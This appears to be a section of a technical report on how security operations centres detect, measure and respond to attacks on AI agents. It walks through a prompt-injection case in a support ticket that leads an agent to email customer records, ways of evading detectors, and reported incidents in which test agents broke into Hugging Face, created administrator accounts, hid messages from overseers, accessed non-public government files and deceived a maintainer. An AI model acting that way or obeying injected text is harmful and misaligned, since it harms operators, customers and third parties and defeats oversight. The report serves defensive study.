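| All messages at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of 50 fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The buffer did best on the harder set and raised the fewest false alarms. Giving the model all the messages did not help, even though they fitted within its limits, so a SOC should not expect good results from pasting a month of logs into a model. But the samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 54% to 86% for 19 of 26 and from 32% to 68% for 13 of 26. Azarafrooz describes the results as a first look at the designs, with unoptimised prompts and models from only one company.

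### Inspecting requests or reading logs

Azarafrooz argues that a SOC should look for these attacks in requests, before the agent acts. He calls sending everything to a SIEM and correlating it later "expensive, slow, and architecturally wrong" for agents, because the attack has succeeded by the time a query fires. For example, the whole plan is visible in a request to summarise a configuration file and post the summary to an outside address.

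He supports this with a result from information theory. The attacker's goal shapes the requests, the requests shape what the agent does, and the agent's actions produce the logs. If each stage depends only on the one before, no later stage can contain more information about the goal:

information about the goal in requests ≥ in actions ≥ in logs

The inequality is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion. It is about what the attacker wants, but the SOC also needs to know what happened. If the email service had rejected c5, the requests to the agent would have been the same, but no data would have left. The inequality also assumes that the attacker works through requests to the agent, but a thief who copies the agent's token can call the customer database directly without sending any.

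A detector may not be able to use all the information available to it. In Azarafrooz's tests, the model that received every message found fewer attacks than the one that received 50 fragments. The tests also do not establish that the buffer gives warning before the harmful step. The model read the fragments in order of rank, not time, so its score measures only whether it identified the attack.

In the refund example, Maria's request is innocent, and the harmful instruction arrives when the agent reads the ticket. Any check made before the agent acts therefore has to cover everything the agent reads and distinguish harmful instructions from the ordinary requests in a support queue.

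The detectors built by Zavrak and by Mehta and colleagues work on records of completed calls, which show that the database returned forty customers and that the email service accepted the message. These records remain useful when the agent makes a mistake or when an attack's wording looks harmless. But they come too late to stop the email, and the harmful read looks the same as the manager's report in the customer database's log.

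Zenity's *Your Security Stack Was Built for a Different Attacker* argues that a SIEM receives separate events, not the chain of decisions behind them. That criticism is fair if the SIEM has not joined its records, but joining them solves much of the problem. Zenity, which sells security for agents, also wants defenders to capture the agent's reasoning, though as the previous section explained, that reasoning may not be the real cause of a call.

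| Where the SOC looks | Evidence in the harmful refund | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | None | Instructions in material the agent reads later |
| Text the agent reads | The injected paragraph | Attacks that look like ordinary content; use of a stolen token |
| The proposed call | A recipient that came from the ticket | Calls that bypass the check; whether the call succeeded |
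| Logs of completed calls | Forty records read and an email accepted | The chance to stop the email; often the reason for the call |

The best time to stop the harmful refund is when the agent proposes the call. By c5, the runtime has a record of who supplied the address, and the agent has not yet sent anything. The path rule can run at this point without a language model, and if it fires, the software can hold the email until Maria confirms the recipient. A false alarm then delays one email instead of blocking it.

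The task and cross-session rules belong in the SIEM because they need records from many calls and several systems. The SIEM can also test whether the check at c5 is working. If every email the agents send must pass that check, each message from the document agent in the email service's log should have a matching approval.

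## Testing coverage and counting false alarms

A detection can look sensible and still never fire, or fire so often that analysts stop reading its alerts. To learn which detections are useful, the SOC has to measure what they cover, test them on replayed attacks and estimate how many false alarms they would raise on an ordinary day.

### Building a coverage table

A coverage table lists each agent, the hops it makes and the behaviours of concern at each hop. A hop is one call or hand-over, shown as a call edge in the agent-call graph. The SOC marks whether each combination passes each test of detection coverage (recording, attribution and examination). The table below covers part of Maria's company and assumes that the email service now logs both names.

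| Agent | Hop | Behaviour of concern | Recorded | Attributable | Detection fired in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | c1, ticket system | Closes tickets in bulk | yes | yes | no, nobody has tested the rule |
| Support agent | c2, customer database | Reads customers unrelated to the ticket | yes | no, the log names only a connector | yes |
| Support agent | c3, hand-over | Passes on a stranger's instruction | no | no | no |
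| Document agent | c4, template store | Copies confidential templates | yes | no, the log holds only a key | no |
| Document agent | c5, email service | Sends data to an address from a ticket | yes | yes | yes |
| Tom's agent | Customer database | Copies customer records | yes | no, the log shows only Tom | no |

The SOC has records for five of the six rows (83%), can attribute two (33%) and has a proven detection for two (33%). Only the email at c5 passes all three tests, so coverage is one in six, or 17%. Multiplying the three shares would give 9%, which is too low because the successes overlap. Rows differ in importance, so the SOC may want to weight each one by how many tasks make the hop or how much damage the behaviour could do.

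Agents that the SOC doesn't know about have no rows, but it can estimate their number from two separate searches. Suppose a search of consent records finds 60 agents, a search of network traffic finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The traffic search found half of the agents in the consent records, so it probably found about half of all agents, which puts the total at about 100. The two searches found 80 different agents, so about 20 are still unknown. This estimate tends to be too low, because if one search misses a home-made script, the other is likely to miss it too.

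Now suppose that the SOC knows 80% of the agents, has records with a usable identifier for 70% of their hops, and has tested detections for 50% of the behaviours of concern. If the three are independent, then:

coverage = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

Whether a hop has usable records and whether a tested detection applies to it are probably not independent. If known and unknown agents are equally active, the SOC has usable records for 56% of all hops. Its tested detections apply to half of the activity, and that half could fall almost entirely within the 56% or mostly outside it, so coverage could be anywhere from 6% to 50%. Engineers tend to write and test detections on the company's own platforms, where the logs are also best, which raises the figure. A team that wrote its rules from a published list of attacks without checking the logs might be near the bottom of the range.

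Coverage can be lower than 28% for two other reasons. Many detections need records from several hops. The rule that checks where an email address came from needs c1, c2 and c5. If each has a 70% chance of a usable record, all three do in only 34% of tasks, which would cut coverage for that rule to about 14%. Attackers also choose their targets rather than hitting agents at random, and an unknown agent with a broad key is an attractive one.

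Most published coverage figures count only how much is logged or monitored. *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, guidance from the Western Australian government's WA SOC, uses the share of assets that an organisation logs, much as the Australian Signals Directorate does. *How to Measure AI Agent Security Coverage*, a post by Bhagyashree for the security vendor Akto, cites a survey by another vendor, Gravitee. The survey put average monitoring coverage of agents at 52%, while executives' confidence in their visibility had risen to 91.8%. Even if the 52% is accurate, it does not show that the monitoring could detect or attribute an attack.

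### ATLAS and OWASP as lists of behaviours

Two public lists are good starting points for choosing the behaviours in the table. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list of ten broad risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The announcement names real incidents or demonstrated attacks for six of the ten, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. MITRE ATLAS (2026) is a more detailed catalogue of attackers' techniques against AI systems. It grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, which helps a SOC decide what to test first.

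This table applies both lists to the refund system:

| Behaviour | OWASP entry | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys an instruction in a ticket | Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection |
| Agent collects forty customer records | Tool Misuse | Data from AI Services |
| Agent emails the records to an outsider | Tool Misuse | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Agent searches old tickets for passwords | Identity and Privilege Abuse | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting |
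| Agent deletes customer records | Tool Misuse | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

The lists help a SOC notice behaviours it had not considered, such as the password search. They are much less useful for scoring coverage. Three of the five rows fall under "Tool Misuse", so a SOC that had tested only the deletion rule could tick that entry and still miss the stolen records.

Even a single ATLAS technique covers a range of attacks. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, describes *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* as including sending emails, creating or changing documents, updating customer records and generating images or videos. A rule on emails covers only one of these. D3FEND does not yet list artifacts (objects such as files or messages that defenders could examine for signs of an attack) for this technique, *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* or *Data Destruction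 via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. The SOC therefore has to work out for itself which records would reveal each technique.

Security teams have already had this problem with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. Vendors label each detection rule with the ATT&CK technique it addresses, and many organisations treat a labelled technique as covered. Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined three commercial rule sets from October 2022 in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* The rules had labels for 48% to 55% of the techniques, but only 25% to 26% after the researchers removed low- and medium-risk rules, which analysts are less likely to prioritise. For 37 threats that at least two rule sets named, vendors often used different labels for overlapping behaviour, so the same label on two products does not mean they detect the same attacks.

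*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) proposes counting implementations, the distinct ways to carry out a technique. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, coverage is 2/8. For the refund, an attacker could take forty records in one call, take them in forty calls, target one victim, spread the theft over forty tickets, or first change the address in a customer's record. A limit on records per call detects one of these five, a limit per task detects two, and the rule on the source of the address detects four.

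Feffer also rates detections by robustness (how hard they are to evade) and precision (how well they separate attacks from normal activity). A rule that looks for the exact wording of a known injection is precise, but an attacker can evade it by rephrasing. A rule that flags every task that reads a customer record and then sends an email is hard to evade, but it also flags legitimate tasks, such as sending refund letters.

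Coverage measured as a percentage of a public list also changes when the list does. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a move to monthly releases. MITRE ATT&CK has also added AI-focused techniques (*Updates*, 2026). A SOC with tested detections for 40 of 100 techniques would fall from 40% to 28% coverage if the list grew by 45, with no change in its defences.

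### Replaying the harmful refund

*FORGE* (2026) illustrates why a rule needs a live test. Its software attacked vulnerable programs, recorded the activity as OpenTelemetry spans and wrote detection rules from those spans. The researchers measured how many of the file paths, commands and web addresses in the rules also appeared in the spans. They caution that a high share would not show that the rules detect attacks, and that showing this would require a replay through a SIEM.

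For the refund task, a test could go like this:

1. Set up a test tenant, a separate copy of the business systems with its own accounts and data, and connect it to the SIEM in the same way as the real one.
2. Create forty fictional customers, each with a unique marker in the name, such as "Quillon-07".
3. Open a mailbox on an outside domain that the company owns.
4. Submit a ticket with the injected paragraph, using that mailbox as the recipient.
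5. Have a tester in Maria's role ask the agent to close the ticket.
6. Search the mailbox and every log for the markers.

The mailbox shows what actually left the company, independently of the logs. The tester can then check each stage of the detection:

| Check | Passes if | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Records | All five calls reach the SIEM with their required fields | The runtime does not log the hand-over at c3 |
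| Identity | The records name both the tester and the agent | The database names only a connector |
| Joins | One graph contains all five calls and links the recipient to the ticket | The email starts a new trace |
| Alert | The intended rule fires and identifies the task | Only an unrelated rule fires |
| Time | The alert arrives soon enough to act on | The rule runs only once an hour |
| Harmless version | The same task without the injected paragraph raises no alert | The rule fires on both |

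If records take five minutes to reach the SIEM and the rule runs hourly, the alert will arrive between 5 and 65 minutes after the email. The last check matters because a rule that fires on every task would pass the alert check. The tester should also try harmless tasks that resemble the attack, such as the letter to an accountant.

Sometimes the model will ignore the injected paragraph, as it should, but this leaves the detection untested. The tester can then have the agent's software make the five calls from a script, with the same credentials and logging. Replaying saved log records is quicker and enough to retest a rule after an edit, but it won't show if a system has stopped sending records.

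One successful test is weak evidence that the alert works reliably. Even if the alert fires in 20 out of 20 tests, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 83% to 100%. The SOC should also repeat the test whenever someone changes the model, the tools, the log format or the rule.

Tests should pay particular attention to exceptions to a rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that exclusions added to suppress false alarms accumulate in detection rule sets and tend to stay there. It also cites researchers who built evasions for widely used SIEM rules and got past nearly half of those rules in a live company network. If the SOC stops alerting on emails to a free email provider because many accountants use it, the next test should send the stolen records to an address at that provider.

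Ready-made tests for agents are at an early stage. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for emulating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. MITRE plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for automating simulated attacks. Until tests for chains of business API calls exist, a SOC will have to write its own.

### Why rare attacks make most alerts false

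Even a detection that passes these tests may be unusable if attacks are rare. Suppose that a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of the harmful ones. The share of its alerts that are real, called its precision, is:

precision = (10 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.95 + 99,990 × false positive rate)

At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms and 9.5 real alerts a day, so under 1% of its alerts are real. For their cost model of SOCs in *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) assume that analysts spend 10 minutes on a low-severity alert, 30 on a medium one and 60 on a high one. The table below uses these times to convert alerts into work.

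| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Alerts that are real | Hours a day at 10 minutes each | At 30 minutes | At 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 | 505 | 1,009 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.7% | 18 | 55 | 109 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49% | 3 | 10 | 19 |

If each alert takes an analyst 30 minutes, a false positive rate of 1% would occupy 63 analysts for a full eight-hour shift, while a rate of 0.01% would occupy slightly more than one.

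Ten harmful sessions a day is an assumption, and the true number may be much lower. With one a day, about 9% of alerts would be real, even at a false positive rate of 0.01%. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, traces discussion of this problem to work by Stefan Axelsson, who called it the base-rate fallacy. It also cites measurements from one large SOC, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were related to real attacks.

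The unit of the false positive rate also matters. If each session has 30 calls and a rule checks every call, a rate of 0.01% per call produces about 300 false alarms a day, compared with 10 at 0.01% per session. A vendor that quotes a false positive rate should therefore state whether it applies to calls, sessions or days.

Small tests cannot establish false-alarm rates this low. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a SOC would need about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. Its own agents produce more than that every day, so it can run a new rule silently for a day and count the matches. If attacks are rare, nearly all of those matches will be false alarms.

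Some SOCs use a language model to screen alerts before an analyst reads them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) recommends judging such a screen by both the share of alerts it passes to analysts and the share of real attacks it wrongly dismisses. A screen that dismissed every alert would score perfectly on the first measure but miss every attack. If a screen dismisses 90% of the false alarms and 20% of the real alerts, then at a false positive rate of 1%, the workload falls from 505 hours to 54, but the share of attacks that reach an analyst falls from 95% to 76%. The savings also have to cover the cost of the software. Casoria and colleagues found that most of the language-model deployments they simulated were unprofitable, and that only highly accurate models made a profit.

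### Detectors of hijacked agents under realistic conditions

Published tests of agent detectors rarely use realistic attack rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Agent-Sentry and Zavrak's detector. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Six did not test the detector on data from a second source.

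The researchers then ran tests on two collections of agent runs. The first, AgentDrift, has 12,536 synthetic runs in five areas of work, such as email and banking. Of these, 5,536 are hijacked runs, 4,000 are ordinary harmless runs, 1,500 are harmless but hard to distinguish from attacks, and 1,500 are failed attacks. The researchers took the second collection from AgentDojo, the test environment for prompt injection. It has 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless ones, recorded with five models.

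The researchers trained most of the detectors on part of AgentDrift and set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, needed no training. It asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions pursues a goal the user did not set. The researchers used AlignmentCheck's own decision rule. The table shows the results on the rest of AgentDrift.

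| What the detector reads | AUROC | Attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged | Alerts that are real if 2% of runs are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as the number of calls and length of results | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and how often each tool ran | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and the order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| All the text in arguments and results | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
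| Request and actions (AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3) | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Request and actions (AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

That detector's AUROC of 0.936 is high, but more than three quarters of its alerts would be false even at a 2% attack rate. At the rate in the earlier example, 10 attacks in 100,000 sessions, it would raise about 4,500 false alarms a day and catch seven of the 10 attacks. The text detector flagged none of the 825 harmless runs, but a sample that small is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 0.4%, or 400 false alarms a day.

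Precision also depends on the kind of harmless run. The detector that used behaviour and tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of difficult ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all difficult. A support desk that gets many unusual but legitimate requests could expect precision closer to the lower figure.

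### When the tools or the benchmark change

Companies regularly give their agents new tools. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some or all of the tools in the test runs, so the detectors treated them as unknown.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | Harmless runs flagged, all known | Harmless runs flagged, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
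| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Behaviour and tool order | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The ranking of the detectors reversed as more calls used unfamiliar tools. The simplest detector moved from last place when all the tools were familiar to first when none were, and the order changed when about half of the calls used unfamiliar tools. The detector that used the order of tools had a special code for unknown ones, but that code never appeared in the training runs, so the code's effect on the score was arbitrary.

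Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with this code during training largely fixed the problem. The retrained detector had an AUROC of 0.943 when the tools were known and 0.794 when none were, and it flagged no more than 7% of harmless runs in either case. New tasks had little effect on detection when they used familiar tools. Zavrak had found a large drop on new tasks, but in AgentDrift all the tasks in one area share the same tools.

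Attackers could also exploit one of the behavioural features, the length of tool results. In AgentDrift, hijacked runs tended to have shorter results. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the injected text, the detector that used tool counts caught 3.3% of attacks, down from 77.1%, and the one that used tool order caught none. They did not test whether the longer injections would still fool an agent.

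The detectors did worst when the researchers trained them on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. Every trained detector had an AUROC between 0.473 and 0.520, which is no better than guessing. The same designs reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo runs, so the task was learnable. The text detector had apparently learned how each collection was made. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74.2% of ordinary harmless training runs but only 4.6% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and no harmless ones.

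AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. Meta had evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo, so these scores may be optimistic. At a 2% attack rate, 9.6% of its alerts would be real with Llama and 32% with Claude. AlignmentCheck reads the user's request and the agent's calls but not the results of those calls. In the refund example, it could detect that closing one ticket does not require forty customer records. If the attacker targeted only the customer named in the ticket, the monitor could not detect that the recipient's address differed from the one on record.

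The study is limited because AgentDrift is synthetic and no attacker adapted to the detectors. The researchers also tested their own designs, a reimplementation of one published detector, and AlignmentCheck outside its normal setting. The reversal of rankings did not appear consistently when they held out parts of AgentDojo. The results are therefore a warning about how researchers test detectors, and do not show how well any particular product works.

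### What an evaluation should report

Abbasi and colleagues recommend that evaluations of these detectors:

- report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold, and average precision over all thresholds, at stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%
- describe the harmless runs, and give the false positive rate for each kind and the detection rate for each kind of attack
- give the share of tool calls that use tools from the training data, and include a test with many new tools
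- fix thresholds without looking at the test data, and train for unknown tools if the agent may get new ones
- include a simple text detector to reveal giveaways in the data, and alter any features that an attacker controls
- compare results on a second benchmark with those of the same design trained on that benchmark, and state how they label failed attacks
- test ready-made monitors in the same way, using the monitors' own decision rules

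A SOC choosing a detector can ask the vendor for the same figures at an attack rate closer to its own. The researchers also advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts. Raising the threshold until the number of alerts is manageable does not make a poor detector useful. When the researchers reset thresholds this way for areas of work the detectors had not seen, the detector that read tool order caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

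## Investigating and stopping an agent, and how past incidents were found

Suppose the company checks recipients only in the SIEM, and its rule fires at 14:35 on the email that the document agent sent at 14:02:41. The alert identifies task 881 and flags the recipient's address because it came from neither the customer database nor Maria's request. An analyst has to work out what caused the email, what data left the company, and what to shut off.

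### Tracing the harmful refund

The analyst first saves evidence that might disappear: the text of ticket 4417, the agents' full prompts, the tool results, and the versions of the model and its instructions. The attacker may be able to edit the ticket, and evidence outside the company is even less secure. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* points out that a web page with an injected instruction can change or vanish before investigators look at it. Incident reports draw mostly on public data, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says excludes an agent's reasoning and browser history, so nobody else is likely to have a copy of the evidence.

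The investigation then follows the call graph backward and forward:

1. **Confirm the alert.** The email service's log shows that it accepted the message, and no customer's record contains the recipient's address.
2. **Walk back to the request.** The delegation chain leads from the document agent through the support agent to Maria. She says she asked only for the ticket to be closed and the refund letter sent.
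3. **Walk back to the injected text.** The data-flow edge leads from the recipient's address to the complaint in ticket 4417. The ticket system's log shows who opened the ticket, when, and from which network address.
4. **Walk forward to the records.** Call c2 returned forty customer records, and the saved copy of the email shows whose details it contained.
5. **Walk forward to other tasks.** The analyst searches for other emails to the same address, other tickets with the same paragraph, and any notes that either agent saved after reading it.

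In the fourth step, the analyst needs the content of the email as well as the number of records read. If the model omitted three of the 40 customers from the email, the details of 37 left the company. An analyst who has only hashes would have to assume that all 40 customers' details did. In the fifth step, tickets still waiting in the queue are the most urgent, because an agent may read one at any moment.

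In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, advises against using an agent's own account of what it did as the record. He would check it against the system logs.

### Choosing what to cut

The analyst can stop one task or shut down everything that uses a connection. A broader shutdown is more likely to stop the harm but also interrupts more legitimate work.

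| What the company cuts | What stops | Legitimate work that also stops | What may still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 881 | The task's remaining steps | Maria's ticket | The same attack through another ticket |
| Tokens 91 and 94 | Calls that use those tokens | Other tasks that share them | New tokens that the agents request |
| Document agent's account | New tokens for that agent | All its letters | Its existing tokens; the support agent |
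| Shared service account | New sign-ins by everything that uses the account | Scripts and other agents | Existing sessions, on some systems |
| Connected application | New access for all its users | Everyone's work through it | Existing tokens; users' personal API tokens |

A token may still work after the company revokes it, depending on how the API validates tokens. Some APIs check each token with the authorisation server, so they reject a revoked one immediately. Many others check only the signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. A company can find out which kind of API it has by revoking a test token and then trying to use it.

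In the refund example, tokens 91 and 94 lasted five minutes each and had expired by 14:07:40, about 27 minutes before the alert. Revoking them would achieve nothing, and the agents could get new ones for the next ticket. If the analyst instead disabled the document agent's account, the authorisation server would stop issuing it tokens, and the agent could send email for at most another five minutes. If tokens lasted an hour, it could continue for up to an hour, so the analyst would also need to block it at the email service.

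A connected application usually also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. Revoking only the access token leaves the refresh token usable, so the analyst has to revoke both. The analyst then has to check for keys that users created separately, like the personal token in the Confluence case.

What the analyst should stop or block depends on the cause. In the harmful refund, the agents' software and credentials are sound, and the malicious instruction is in a paragraph of a ticket. The analyst can stop task 881, quarantine every ticket containing that paragraph, and block the recipient's address. Until the company has a check on recipients, it can require a person to approve the document agent's emails before they are sent. If a thief had copied the agent's key, none of these steps would help, and the company would have to replace the key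 even though that would interrupt all the agent's work.

Stopping an agent does not always stop what it has started. Letters already in a queue may still go out. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause damage. If it has paid a refund but not yet recorded it, a restarted copy may pay it again. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) recommends a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels its queued actions.

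### Agent speed and automatic suspension

Only 30 seconds passed between the read at c2 and the email at c5, so no analyst could have intervened. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* sets a response target of under one hour for critical incidents, such as a breach of personal data, and under four hours for a successful prompt injection. The harmful refund counts as both, but even the one-hour limit is 120 times the length of the attack.

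In longer attacks, a response within an hour can still prevent much of the harm. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions that the company reconstructed for each day:

| Date | Actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
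| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

On the busiest day, the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds. At that rate, they would have taken about 160 actions while an analyst spent 30 minutes on an alert, and about 1,280 by the time a response came four hours later.

Analysts can use AI to speed up an investigation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety controls blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model, which it could download and run on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A SOC that plans to do the same should choose and test a model before an incident.

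The alternative to waiting for an analyst is to suspend the agent automatically when an alert fires. This is worthwhile on average if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the share of alerts that are real, H is the harm that a suspension prevents and C is the cost of a wrong one. Put another way, H must exceed C multiplied by the number of false alarms per real alert. For the earlier example of 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them harmful, the threshold depends on the false positive rate:

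| False positive rate | False alarms per real alert | Time suspended per day, at 30 minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 105 | 505 hours |
| 0.1% | 10.5 | 55 hours |
| 0.01% | 1.05 | 10 hours |

The last column shows the total time the agent would be suspended each day if every alert suspended the whole agent until an analyst had checked it, and no two suspensions overlapped. At a rate of 0.1% or more, the total exceeds 24 hours, so the agent would hardly ever run. Holding only the suspicious task would disrupt far less work. At 0.1%, about 110 of 100,000 tasks would wait for a decision each day and the rest would continue.

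H includes only harm that has not yet happened. By 14:35 the email had already been sent, so suspending the document agent could prevent only further thefts. Automatic suspension also lets outsiders disrupt the company, because anyone who learned which text triggers it could shut down the support desk with a few tickets. A sensible default is to hold single tasks automatically but have a person decide whether to disable an agent or application, with exceptions for agents that can do severe damage in minutes.

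### Manifold's ledger of incidents

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of agent incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger listed 59 incidents as of 30 October 2026. It includes only publicly reported incidents in which an agent took a harmful action its operator did not intend. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026 and include escapes from test environments and attacks on software suppliers.

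The ledger can't be used to estimate how common such incidents are or how often security controls catch them. It leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, and a company that stops an agent early may have nothing to announce. ITPro mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking into tens of thousands of breaches by their agents. If that is even roughly right, the ledger's 59 incidents are a tiny and unusual sample.

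The median time from an incident's first action to its disclosure was 70 days. This includes the time companies spent investigating, fixing the problem and deciding what to publish, so it does not measure how long detection took. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold has a commercial interest in showing that existing controls miss agents, but anyone can check its claims about missing details against the public disclosures.

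### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data sets. Each company noticed part of the activity, and they took several days to connect the two parts. The dates in the table come from Hugging Face and from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

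| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool reports a port sweep, a scan for services that respond on a network. Responders trace it to the test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal server. Responders find that agents have gained administrator access, and take the server offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
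| 8 July | Agents reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool reports unusual identity-related API calls. |
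| 20 July | The companies match their evidence. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through a system that uses a language model to sort security records. The system flagged the compromise by correlating several signals, as no single record revealed the agents. The disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, says the detection happened "earlier this week", which means two to four days after the production compromise began on 11 July.

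OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the compromise began. It concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network and included nothing that pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion, and that one of OpenAI's server names appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

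Alerts fired on 27 June and 5 July, and OpenAI staff investigated both. Zack Korman, who discovered the Copilot audit gap, therefore went too far when he told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". The failure was in what staff did after investigating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which may explain why the first alert did not seem alarming. OpenAI says its detection and response leaders also did not yet appreciate that the agents were exchanging messages.

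Containment took more than a week and widened as OpenAI learned more. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages, and blocked the test from running. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. The agents had also obtained a key that signs access tokens. A company in that position has to replace the key, because an intruder who holds it can sign new tokens after the old ones are revoked.

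### The Australian portal and the UK test

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching government spending on medicines when it accessed non-public files on a government portal. Goli dates the access to 18 June 2026. Services Australia, the agency concerned, was not notified until 10 September, 84 days later. Goli does not say who noticed the access or which record revealed it. OpenAI may have known about the access for only part of those 84 days.

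The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found its incident much faster. During a test of hacking ability, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Goli reports that the team contained the incident within an hour.

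Goli attributes the difference to visibility, and AISI's monitoring clearly worked. But AISI was monitoring a test system, which probably had little ordinary traffic among which an anomaly could go unnoticed. Unusual outbound data would be much harder to recognise at a company whose agents email customers all day.

### Which cases involved delegated credentials

None of these three incidents resembles the harmful refund. The agent on the Australian portal was an outsider with no account from the agency, and AISI's agent was working in a test. Nobody at Hugging Face had granted the agents access there. They used tokens that the company's users had accidentally exposed, and later credentials they took from its systems.

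One part of the OpenAI case does involve delegated access. OpenAI had given its test agents a shared credential for an internal software server, and they used it to leave messages for one another. This is an example of harm through permitted calls. Because the agents shared the credential, it cannot be used to tell which agent left which message. OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new tests on 5 and 6 July.

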